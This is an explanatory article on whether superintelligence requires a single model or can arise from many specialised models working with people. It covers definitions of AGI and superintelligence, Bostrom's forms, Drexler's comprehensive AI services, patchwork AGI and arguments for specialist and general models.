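# Whether superintelligence needs a single model or can come from many specialised models working with people

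## Superintelligence, single models and systems of models

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Popular accounts have usually pictured it as a single enormous machine mind. Since AI companies began running their models in large groups, it has also become common to picture a system in which many models divide the work while people write the instructions, judge the results and discard the bad ones. Whether superintelligence needs a single model or can come from such a system is a technical question about where ability comes from. The question also matters for control, because people who work inside a system may have chances to steer it that people outside it lack.

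A biologist who wants a drug that blocks a certain protein in a parasite could use a single model or several. With a single model, the biologist types in the problem and waits. The model uses what it learned in training about parasites, proteins and chemistry to work out the protein's likely shape, propose a molecule and explain the choice. With several models, the biologist directs the work. One model searches published papers. AlphaFold, a specialised model from Google DeepMind, predicts the protein's shape. Another model proposes three hundred molecules, and a model trained on toxicity data scores them. The biologist removes the molecules that no laboratory could make, rewrites the instructions and runs the models again. Both approaches could produce the same molecule. But with several models, the biologist can see and change what passes between them, and an error by any one of them can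 spoil what the others do next.

### Models, agents and the software around them

In this context, a model is a computer program that turns an input, usually text, into an output. What it can do depends on its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that the developer adjusts during training to improve the outputs. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the developer can copy them exactly onto as many computers as it can afford. A prompt is the input someone gives the model on a particular occasion, such as a question, instructions and documents to work from. It affects the model's output without changing the weights.

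General models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from many domains at once. A specialist model, such as AlphaFold, learns one domain. A general model prompted to act as a toxicologist is still a general model, because its weights have not changed. Much of what looks like a team of specialists is one general model given several prompts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, calls the specialisation in today's AI groups "often superficial" and finds that the efficiency gains often come from working in parallel instead.

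An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools to take many steps towards a goal. Software passes the model's output to a tool, such as a web browser or a database, and returns the result as new input. This software can greatly affect the results, so a claim about what one model can do is partly a claim about the software that runs it. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments and have to infer the goal. The model scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

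In the single-model arrangement, one set of weights does the whole task. A system of models uses software to pass work between several models, or several copies of one. The orchestrator splits the task, hands out the pieces and assembles the results. It can be an ordinary program with fixed rules, or it can be a model. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), for example, describes a "Principal Investigator" agent, perhaps a large general model, that acts as the architect of a team. A router only chooses which model answers a given request. A verifier decides whether to accept an output, and may be a person, a program or another model. In the drug example, the biologist is both orchestrator and final verifier. A swarm is a group of many agents that work on a shared problem at the same time and can communicate.

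Orchestrators often hand out bounded tasks, which have a set goal, limited resources and an end. For example, an orchestrator might ask a model to score three hundred molecules by midnight rather than to keep a parasite under control. Adding a verifier helps less where errors are correlated, meaning that the models tend to go wrong on the same cases. If a toxicity model and its verifier both learned from the same faulty data, the verifier will let the same bad molecules through.

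### Where the bar for superintelligence lies

Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. This standard is modest for any one task, but meeting it across most tasks is demanding. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things from the start, because current models already outperform people in many respects but are not general enough to qualify.

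In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that today's methods still lack something needed for human-level AGI, such as the ability to keep learning after training. Without an agreed test, the two sides may mean different things by AGI.

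The same paper sets a much higher bar for superintelligence. The system must exceed what large groups of experts can do on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The paper's example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology available in 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform that group and work perhaps ten times faster or more.

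The comparison specifies 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a date, a comparison with "humans" has no fixed meaning. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at anything by first building one and then asking it for the answer. They could not build one in ten years with 2010 technology.

Success in one field does not meet this definition. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaFold for that reason, along with AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that the equations for the motion of fluids can develop a singularity, a point where smooth flow breaks down, in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the question as roughly 90 years old. The system did what generations of mathematicians had not, but only on that problem, and the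 definition requires AI to outperform people at nearly everything they do.

The definition does not favour one model over many. Genewein and colleagues note that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of running copies, and say they set the bar high partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives. They also considered a stricter test, under which a system counts as superintelligent only if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected it partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would have no role. Even where people could add no useful thinking, they would still be needed to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile. Without this test, the definition does not settle how much of the performance may come from people before the label "artificial" stops fitting, for example if ten thousand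 scientists and their models clear the bar together.

### Why superintelligence is not all-knowing

No model can know and do everything. Genewein and colleagues write that superintelligence is "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they list its limits. Information cannot travel faster than light, and erasing it takes energy. An experiment on a living organism can go no faster than the organism's biology allows, unless a simulation is precise enough to replace it. Measurements have finite precision, which limits prediction. Some problems, at least in their worst cases, need more computation than any machine could supply, and mathematical logic rules out a general method for answering certain questions. We cannot tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could achieve particular feats, such as curing ageing or restoring the pre-industrial climate.

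The mathematical theory of ideal intelligence supports the same conclusion. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both helped write *From AGI to ASI*, proposed a score that averages an agent's performance over every computable task and gives simpler tasks more weight. Each extra bit in a task's shortest description halves its weight. The agent with the highest possible score is a theoretical one called AIXI. Even AIXI starts out ignorant of its surroundings and learns about them by considering every computable hypothesis and revising the probabilities as it makes observations. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so real systems can only approach its performance.

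All this weakens one apparent advantage of the single model. Superintelligence depends on how well the whole system performs, including whatever it can look up, compute or test. A superintelligence therefore does not have to hold every fact in its weights, and a group of models can be superintelligent even if no member knows everything.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

An early definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom also left open how a superintelligence would be built. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, including social skills and general wisdom. It could run on one computer, on a group of networked computers, or in cultured brain tissue. Bostrom compares it with the best individuals, while Genewein and colleagues compare it with the best large groups, so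 a system could meet his standard well before theirs.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, uses the book's wording to describe a collective superintelligence as "a system composed of a large number of smaller intellects" that together far outperform any existing thinking system across a wide range of general fields. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, even if it is no faster at other tasks. The comparison is with the gap between humans and other animals, since a chimpanzee given a thousand years, or a thousand chimpanzees together, would presumably still not do algebra.

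Each form suits different work. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains that a collective does best on tasks that people can split into parts and complete in parallel, and that it improves when it gains members or better organisation. The guide also notes that the members have to communicate, and that the group cannot finish an indivisible piece of work as quickly as a single fast mind could. Companies, governments and academic fields all move slowly compared with the people in them. However, a group often brings together different knowledge and approaches.

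Bostrom held that any of the three forms could eventually build the others, so they can all reach the same abilities in the end but differ in what they can do directly. It is harder to say whether collective ability can substitute for quality in the meantime, and much of the disagreement about systems of models is about this question. The forms can also overlap. Ten thousand copies of a model that reads a book in seconds are both fast and collective, and if each copy could also grasp what no person can, they would have quality as well.

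### Four questions inside "one or many"

The question of whether superintelligence will be one model or many combines at least four questions, and their answers can differ for the same system.

The plainest difference between a single model and a system of models is how many sets of weights they use. Different sets can hold different skills and may fail on different tasks, and a developer can replace one without retraining the rest. If a system has only one set, every part of it has the same weaknesses.

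A developer can run thousands of agents from the same weights, each with its own prompt and record of the work so far, because copying a model is exact and takes little compute compared with training. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the fluid-motion proof took 10,000 agents 88 hours, or about a century of agent time if all of them ran throughout. OpenAI attributes the proof to "an internal model". Both descriptions can be correct, since many agents can run from one model. The number of agents can also change during a task. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes agents that start new copies of themselves when a task is complex, give the copies subtasks and then recombine the results.

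Systems of models can also differ in who owns the parts. One company may build everything and run it to a central plan, or agents from many developers may trade services, and their trading may produce abilities that nobody designed. Genewein and colleagues take both possibilities seriously. They suggest that copies of one agent could exchange information so quickly that central direction would work far better than in human organisations, while an economy of agents could coordinate itself through auctions and prices. A company that owns all the parts can in principle change or halt them together, but in a market of agents there may be nobody who can.

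Finally, people can be inside or outside the loop. They are inside when the work cannot proceed without their decisions, as when the biologist strikes molecules off the list, and outside when they set a goal and collect a result. This does not depend on the number of models, since a user can check every step of a single model's work and a swarm can run for days with nobody watching. A system of models also does not need a human manager to organise it. Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, had expected that people would have to organise their agents much as they would build a company, but he reports in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) that newer models learned to organise groups of agents themselves.

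### Four borderline cases

The four questions sort out some cases that the words "single" and "many" leave unclear.

| Case | Sets of weights | Running copies | Developers | People inside the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mixture-of-experts model answering a question | One | One | One | Not necessarily |
| A thousand copies of one model | One | A thousand | One | Not necessarily |
| A general model that calls AlphaFold | Two | One of each, or more | One or two | Not necessarily |
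| A research institute that uses AI | Usually several | Many | Usually several | Yes |

The mixture-of-experts model has the most misleading name, because it is a single model. Its network contains many sub-networks, called "experts", and a small built-in selector sends each fragment of text to a few of them. This saves computation because most of the network stays idle at any moment. Genewein and colleagues credit the design with making models of a trillion parameters manageable. The developer trains the experts and the selector together. An expert cannot answer a question by itself, and it need not correspond to a subject such as chemistry.

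Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, produce something like a debate among several points of view, and that this structure accounts for part of their advantage on hard problems. When the researchers primed and amplified the conversation, accuracy also changed. Training that rewarded only correct answers increased the conversational behaviour too. This is evidence that a single model can provide some benefits of a group. It is still one model rather than a system of models, because it generates the whole debate itself in one stream of text.

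A thousand copies of one model form a system of models, but a narrow one. They can try a thousand routes to a proof at once, but they start with the same knowledge and blind spots. Different prompts and histories make them differ somewhat. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far such a uniform group can be more than a faster version of one member.

When a general model calls AlphaFold, the user may see only one chat window, but the system uses two sets of weights. The general model is the orchestrator and AlphaFold is a specialist. If the developer later trained the general model to predict protein shapes equally well, the system would become a single model with one set of weights, and the user would notice no difference.

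Writers on this subject disagree most sharply about whether a research institute could be a superintelligence. Bostrom denied that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do badly at many things an individual does easily. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argues in Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies and religions all show capabilities that people do not have on their own. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with large groups of experts, so an institute staffed by people alone cannot qualify, but one that also runs thousands of agents might. Bostrom's objection would be somewhat weaker for such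 an institute, since an orchestrator could hold a conversation on behalf of the whole.

### Who expects which outcome

Several recent works support the idea that advanced AI could come from many agents rather than one model. Evans and colleagues call the vision of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong" in its basic assumption, and expect billions of people to interact with hundreds of billions of agents or more. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, think it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of AGI, an idea they trace to Eric Drexler's 2019 model of AI as a collection of limited services. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*,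 reject the view that enlarging one model is the only way to reach AGI.

The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that adding more agents will be enough to create superintelligence. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reads the available experiments as showing that more agents solve many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. An editor's preface to the essay adds that the underlying models are improving at a steady and impressive rate, "swarm or no swarm", which is a reason to keep watching single models.

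Genewein and colleagues see four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models, new kinds of algorithm, groups of agents, and AI that speeds up AI research. They expect progress on several at once and do not favour any one of them. They also say that nobody yet knows whether a given amount of computing power produces more intelligence when used for a bigger model or for a bigger group of agents.

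## The case that general capability can come from many limited services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the most detailed argument that AI could become general without any single general system. He called the result "comprehensive AI services" in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report he wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute between 2016 and 2018. At the time, researchers who worried about AI mostly pictured a single agent that pursues a goal and improves itself until it can do anything. Drexler thought this picture was based too much on human minds, and he started instead from how developers make AI systems and what people use them for. He also argued that people could control a collection of services more easily than a single agent, but his claim about capability could be true even if his claim about control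 is false.

### From research and development to general intelligence

Drexler's workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), reduce the argument to six short questions and answers. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks or, in Drexler's terms, provide services. In time they will be able to perform every task that people perform. Research and development consists of such tasks, so AI can automate it too, and improvements in the technology then speed up further improvements until the services cover everything.

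A service is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) explained that a service does what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". These bounds limit the task, not the knowledge the system can use to do it. A translation system, for example, translates a text and then stops. Learning chemistry would help it translate a chemistry book, and learning psychology would help it translate a novel, but however much it learned, its task would still end when it finished translating the text.

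The step about research and development is a short deduction. If advances in AI gradually automate all human tasks, they will also gradually automate the work of AI researchers, which consists of human tasks. Drexler could already point to examples from 2017, when programs found better designs for neural networks and better algorithms for training them. People still had to define the range of options the programs searched, and he expected new ideas to depend on human insight for some time. No system has to rewrite itself in this process, because the technology as a whole improves when one system helps to build another.

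The argument depends on one service, which develops new services. When a client asks for something that no existing system can do, this service interprets the request, asks about whatever is unclear, proposes a design, builds and tests it, and monitors it in use. Several narrower systems could share this work. With such a service, the collection of services can grow to meet any demand, and Drexler holds that general intelligence is this open-ended ability to acquire new capabilities. In his phrase "comprehensive AI services", the word "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in AGI.

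To reach that conclusion, he had to separate the ability to learn from skill, which people usually treat as the same thing. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems, and a human being has both abilities. AI developers routinely separate them, since training produces a model whose weights stay fixed while it works. The development services can therefore have the ability to learn while the systems they produce have the skills, and no single system needs every skill.

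The final step is almost true by definition. Drexler writes that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could do more than comprehensive services has either misunderstood the idea or doubts that it is feasible. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the services can be comprehensive. They might never cover everything, or doing so might take resources that a single general model would not need. They might also be slow, because a client whose task has no service must wait for one, whereas a person can try an unfamiliar task straight away.

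### How a request finds its service

A large collection of services is useful only if people can find the right one for a task. To make this possible, Drexler treats tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of the space, like a tile on a floor. Broader services cover larger regions, and the gaps are tasks that no service yet performs.

Neural networks already represent images, sentences and products as long lists of numbers, or vectors, and a router could use the same method. It would turn the request into a vector *q*, compare it with a vector *k* for each service, and choose the closest match. A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity:

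*q* · *k* / (|*q*| |*k*|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results, and dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way. For two random vectors with many entries, it is almost always near 0, so a clearly higher score is unlikely to be due to chance.

When no existing service can handle a request, a second layer of services trains a new system for the task. This layer covers a very broad range of tasks, but it is slow and expensive to use the first time for each one. Drexler imagines a third layer that does more fundamental research, for tasks that the usual training methods cannot handle.

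Looking up the nearest service takes little computing time. Drexler cites an algorithm that found the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds, and the retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. But a routing error could do far more harm than a bad product recommendation, since picking the wrong toxicity model could ruin a drug project. Finding the nearest service also does not determine how to divide a task that needs twenty services.

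### Designing a drug through services

Drexler discussed biomedical research because other writers had given "curing cancer" as an example of a goal someone might set for a single powerful agent. He found it hard to imagine developers treating the whole field as one task for one system to learn. Even a single new treatment draws on many separate areas of expertise.

He sketched a chain of services for engineering design that begins with a conversation and ends with a tested proposal. A version adapted for the biologist who wants to block a protein in a parasite might work as follows.

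| Service | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The biologist's request in ordinary language | An informal description of the drug, and questions about anything unclear |
| Specification | The informal description | Measurable requirements, such as how tightly the drug must bind and how toxic it may be |
| Structure prediction | The protein's sequence | The protein's likely shape |
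| Generation | The shape and the requirements | Candidate molecules |
| Simulation and scoring | The candidates | A score for each one against each requirement |
| Synthesis planning | The best candidates | A way to make each molecule, or a warning that there is none |
| Criticism | The shortlist | Risks and weaknesses that the other services missed |
| Library | Finished designs | Parts that later projects can reuse |

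Generation and scoring would repeat many times, each round starting from the best molecules of the last. The biologist might see the results and relax a requirement, which would send the work back to an earlier step. Suppose the parasite lives in cattle and no service predicts toxicity in cattle. A development service would gather the data, train a model, test it and add it to the collection. The biologist would have to wait for this, but anyone who later developed a cattle drug could use the model immediately. Laboratory experiments and clinical trials would still take time, and Drexler expected human oversight of both to continue, since law and research ethics require it.

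Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford, already works somewhat like this. It uses a language model to direct 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases (Drexler, 2025, *Orchestrating Intelligence*). Some of the packages contain trained models of their own. An AI agent helped to assemble the collection, which is a modest example of a service helping to build other services. These counts don't measure how good Biomni's answers are. An important difference from the 2019 plan is that Biomni's orchestrator is a general model.

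### Objections to the capability claim

AI safety researchers who responded to the report in 2019 accepted much of it. Several expected limited services to take over a great deal of human work before any single system could do everything. But they doubted that the services would stay ahead of single systems.

One doubt was about tasks that are hard to divide between services. Someone writing an essay about a difficult idea keeps an overall impression of it, draws on broad background knowledge, and revises the impression while writing. If one service analysed the idea and another wrote the essay, they would have to pass that changing impression back and forth. The drug project has the same weakness, because a scoring service may return only "too toxic" when the generation service also needs the reason.

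Drexler answers that a single system must also interpret the request, set requirements, generate candidates and test them, and that "hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." This is true of the functions, but it does not show that they are as easy to connect across separate services as inside one network. Within a network, training can find whatever internal signals work best. Separate services need an agreed format, and much information may be lost if people must be able to read it. Drexler did allow for distinct but closely integrated components, and in *Orchestrating Intelligence* he goes further and expects models to exchange vectors directly instead of text. That could make integration easier, but it would also make communication between models harder for people to read, and readable communication is one of the main attractions of a divided system.

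Recent history also supported the critics. In image recognition and language processing, single networks trained end to end, from raw input to final result, had beaten pipelines of separately designed parts. Some critics expected this pattern to repeat, with structured systems arriving first because they need less computing power, and unified systems overtaking them once developers had enough computing power and data.

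Drexler replied that end-to-end training works well within a task but makes little sense across all tasks. In his 2018 talk he imagined one system that learns organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and asked what reward could train it. He did not think this was "a coherent idea". The report adds an argument about driving. Children rarely chase balls into the road, so a system trained only on roads may never learn to expect it. A separate model of human behaviour, trained in many settings, including playgrounds where children chase balls constantly, could supply the knowledge that the driving system lacks.

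The driving example makes a persuasive case for broad experience, but it supports using a single model equally well. One large model trained on roads, playgrounds and everything else would also use its knowledge of playgrounds when driving. The example counts against narrow training, which a developer can avoid without building separate services.

A third objection was that separate services would duplicate abilities. People use much the same mental abilities for most of what they do, and AI services would probably also overlap, since so many of them need language, planning and some understanding of people. It may be cheaper to build those abilities once. If a specialist costs *S* to build from scratch, a general model costs *G*, and adapting the general model to one task costs *a*, then covering *n* tasks costs *nS* with separate specialists and *G* + *na* with the general model. The general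 model is therefore cheaper once *n* exceeds *G*/(*S* − *a*). If a specialist costs $10 million, the general model $900 million and each adaptation $1 million, the two approaches cost the same at 100 tasks. At 1,000 tasks, the specialists cost $10 billion and the general model with its adaptations costs $1.9 billion. This is a problem for the theory because it expects services to cover every task, and the case for building the general model first gets stronger as the number of tasks grows.

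Drexler thought that critics who complained about cost were imagining a universal system and asking what it would cost to cut it into pieces, whereas engineers start with components and combine them. Sharing a component among many clients also spreads its cost. But if the shared component handles language, reasoning and general knowledge, it is already a general model.

Finally, a general agent might arrive as soon as the services did. A system that combines services for unfamiliar tasks needs a broad understanding of the world, so it could be the general agent that the services were meant to make unnecessary. And if services can build any kind of AI, someone can use them to build an AGI agent. Drexler agreed with the last point and thought that people probably would build one unless somebody prevented it. But he maintained that powerful services would come first and would leave little practical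 reason to want the agent. His critics saw no reason to expect the agent to come much later than the services.

### What large language models changed

OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 a month after the report came out, and later developments contradicted some of Drexler's expectations. In the report, he had called generality "a challenge, not a default" and found it difficult to imagine one system generalising across all human knowledge. Language models also offered an answer to the puzzle about rewards. A model trained to predict the next piece of text learns some chemistry and some ancient Greek from the same objective, because people have written about both. Training on text alone will not teach a robot to play tennis, but it covers far more of the list than Drexler thought any single objective could.

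In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler admits that he had no idea how strong and general language models could become. By 2023 he had already accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he once believed. He had also accepted that the models seriously weakened his claim that a general system would be more complicated to build than a set of services, though he did not think they had refuted it. But he thought the new models also supported his case, because a general model can fill a narrow role. Its generality makes this easier, since a developer can adapt the model with a prompt or a little extra training instead of starting again.

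By 2025 he had developed this into a new division of labour, in which general capability is one speciality among others. Large models interpret requests, track the context and decide what is needed, while smaller models supply depth in particular fields. A large model acting as orchestrator must be good at choosing where to send each question, but does not need to be able to answer them all.

The new version includes an economic argument. The computing power needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Efficient training increases the data in proportion to the parameters, so the computing power needed grows with the square of the model's size, and a model one-tenth as large needs about one-hundredth as much. The computing power used to train one model of 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models of 50 billion, or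 10,000 models of 5 billion. The 100 models would have ten times as many parameters in total as the single large model, and the 10,000 models would have a hundred times as many.

These figures overstate the gain in knowledge. Every small model would have to learn language and some general reasoning before it could specialise, so the collection would store the same basics thousands of times. Some problems may also be too hard for any small model, however many a developer can afford. Drexler himself notes that the calculation covers only computing.

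Drexler attributes the limited results so far to the difficulty of building specialists and coordinating them. To build a good specialist, someone has to choose the field, select the data and recognise bad answers, and people with those skills work more often in hospitals, universities and engineering firms than in AI companies. AI companies have found it easier to train a larger general model. Coordination has been difficult too, because somebody has to choose the specialists and carry the context from one to the next. Drexler expects AI to make both tasks easier. He cites NovelSeek, a system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in which several agents develop training methods and model designs for particular scientific tasks. NovelSeek is closer than Biomni to the service central to his 2019 argument, because it produces new AI.

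In 2019, Drexler expected general capability to build up as developers combined limited systems, but developers first trained general models and then built systems out of them. He was right that advanced AI would often consist of many components connected by software, and that AI would be used to coordinate other AI. He was less right about how different the components would be. So far, developers have made much more progress in combining components than in specialising them, and many apparent teams of specialists are one general model with several prompts.

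The theory holds up almost entirely if "service" means any bounded task that a system performs for a client. A general model prompted to check a molecule's toxicity is then providing a service. Read this way, the theory describes today's AI well, but it would also describe nearly any other way of using AI for set jobs. General models have undercut the bolder idea that generality would come from separate limited systems.

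### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues revived the bolder idea in *Distributional AGI Safety*, when capable general models already existed. Their "patchwork AGI" would be a group of agents that are general only together, because their skills and tools complement one another. In their example of a financial report, one agent plans the work and assigns the parts, another finds company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The group can produce the report even if none of the four could do so alone.

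Much of the reasoning is economic. The best general model is an expensive way to do most jobs, so businesses often settle for a cheaper one that is good enough. This demand could support a large market of specialised agents, and effort would then shift from building one model that does everything to building routers and other ways to connect existing agents. AGI would then be a state that an economy of agents reaches, and it might be hard to say exactly when it did.

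Drexler's services come out of an organised development process, and the collection becomes general because part of it can build whatever is missing. A patchwork doesn't need such a part. Its agents may come from unrelated companies, and it becomes general when enough of them can find each other and work together. This makes a patchwork easier to reach by accident but less certain to cover every task, because companies may not build agents for work that customers pay little for. Tomašev and colleagues focus mostly on making such a group safe, and they present the patchwork more as a possibility to prepare for than as a forecast.

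The hypothesis also requires a period in which the group is general and its best member is not, so it becomes harder to defend as single models become more general. If AGI has already arrived in a single model, as Brockman's remark about GPT-6 Astra implies, that period is over. If today's models still lack something essential, a group could become general before any single model does, provided that its members do not all lack the same thing, as agents running on copies of one model probably would.

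### Intelligence as a social process

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas make the broader claim in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence has always been social. They think its great advances came from new ways of sharing and storing knowledge rather than from better individual brains. Language let people build on what earlier generations had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy later stored knowledge and procedures outside anyone's head. A scribe in ancient Sumer could keep the grain accounts without understanding the economy that depended on them. Evans and colleagues expect the next advance to come in the same way, from a growing society of people and AI agents, which they compare to a city.

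Drexler's case depends on the division of labour. A chemist and an accountant achieve more together because each has learned something the other has not. Evans and colleagues put more weight on argument. Members of a group challenge one another, catch mistakes and reconcile their views, which can help even when they all have the same training. This is why the apparent debates inside reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 matter to their case. But those debates take place within a single set of weights, so intelligence may well be social and still fit inside one model.

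The historical argument has a similar limit. People had to cooperate because one brain can hold only so much, speech is slow, and nobody can copy a skill directly from one head to another. Developers can enlarge a model and quickly copy everything it has learned. Some of the reasons human intelligence became social may therefore be weaker for machines, but others should remain. Even a very large model has to obtain facts that are not in its training data, and much of what it would need to develop a new drug is in laboratories, hospital records and people's unwritten experience.

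## Specialist models compared with one general model

Whether a specialist model outperforms a general one depends on what the comparison holds equal. At equal size, the specialist should usually do better in its own domain, because all its capacity is devoted to that domain. But developers rarely build the two at equal size. The largest general models have been trained with far more data and computing power than almost any specialist, and they can also use skills learned in other domains. A system of specialists also needs a router to choose the right model, and the router's mistakes lower the system's performance.

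### The case for specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that the field should replace AGI as its goal. They propose aiming for a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure such a system by how quickly it learns something new, because a list of skills to test would never end.

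The proposal starts from the view that human intelligence is not very general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but a modern chess program beats him easily, and he seems good at chess only by comparison with other people. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people specialise in the tasks that mattered for survival and fail to notice most of what they cannot do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that the brain is general because, like a computer, it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of these. Their reply is more useful than the objection for choosing between specialist models and a general one, because every developer has limited resources.

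One technical argument for specialist models relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no learning or search method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. A method that gains on some problems must therefore lose on others. The theorem supports specialisation less than it seems to, because most of those possible problems are noise with no pattern, and nobody needs to solve them. The problems people care about share language, arithmetic and physics, and a general model can improve on all of them by learning what they share. The theorem does mean that a learner has to make assumptions, but these can be about the ordinary world rather than about one domain.

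Negative transfer is a better argument. When a model learns several tasks, they compete for the same weights, and a change that improves one can make another worse. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a general model has capacity *C* and covers *n* domains. A share *s* of the capacity holds skills that every domain uses, and the domains divide the rest equally. The capacity available for any one domain is then:

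*C* × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

With 100 domains and 30% of the capacity shared, a general model has about 0.31*C* available for each domain, less than a third of what a specialist of the same size has. But a general model ten times as large has about 3.1*C* available, which is more than the specialist has. Real networks do not divide their capacity this neatly. Still, the specialist has more capacity for its domain only when the two models are similar in size, and a company can often afford a much larger general model because customers in every domain pay for it.

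Goldfeder and colleagues expect that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would be worse at proteins than a specialist, but they concede that this might not hold if the AI developed specialised parts internally. Mixture-of-experts models already do this to some extent, by using different parts of one network for different inputs. So the best performance may require specialisation but not separate models.

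In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), Belova, Kansal and colleagues at Princeton University propose "societies" of "domain-specific superintelligences". Each would be a small language model, perhaps with 3 to 32 billion parameters, that is superhuman in only one field. This is a looser use of "superintelligence" than the usual definition. A small general model would act as orchestrator. If asked to evaluate a new drug, for example, it would send some questions to a biochemistry model and others to a legal model, and the specialists would then reconcile their findings.

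The plan is original mostly in how it would train the specialists. Belova and colleagues think general models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, because those fields already have rigorous formal structures. In other fields, developers would first have to build them. In medicine, they could turn textbooks and research articles into a knowledge graph, a network of facts with labelled links between them. One link might record that a drug blocks an enzyme, and another that the enzyme breaks down a second drug. A program could follow both links to produce a question about taking the drugs together, along with the reasoning that answers it. Thousands of such questions would train the small model to combine facts as well as recall them.

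Running only the relevant small models would use much less energy per answer, and some could run on a phone. But a good knowledge graph takes expert work, and much of medicine or law may not fit into one. A developer could also train a large general model on the same questions, and it would then have the medical structure as well as everything else it had learned.

Specialist models are also easier to repair, according to *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025). A narrow model needs fewer tests, its errors are easier to define, and changing it cannot damage the system's performance in another field, as changes to a general model often do. Most of the group works at Martian, which builds model routers and so has a commercial interest in systems of many models, but the ease of repair does not depend on specialists being more accurate.

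### What a general model gains from breadth

The main argument for general models is that knowledge from one domain often solves problems in another, though how often this happens is disputed, even for people. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell hold that intelligence means doing "more with less", as when the inverse square law describes gravity, light and electric force with one formula. In their view, a vast collection of separate calculators would have many capabilities but would not be intelligent.

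Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that this standard would exclude most human thinking, because expertise is surprisingly narrow. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart cases, and radiologists, who search images for a living, are no better than anyone else at finding Wally. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, experts had more trouble adapting than novices. Kilov argues that if human experts still count as intelligent, then an "archipelago of experts" with millions of narrow modules could count as general intelligence too.

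One of Kilov's own examples shows what such an archipelago would lack. In 1980 two psychologists asked people how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that would also harm healthy tissue. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some participants had already read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. When they read the story as part of a memory exercise, only 3 of 15 solved the problem. In another version, participants were told to use the story as a hint, and all of them solved it.

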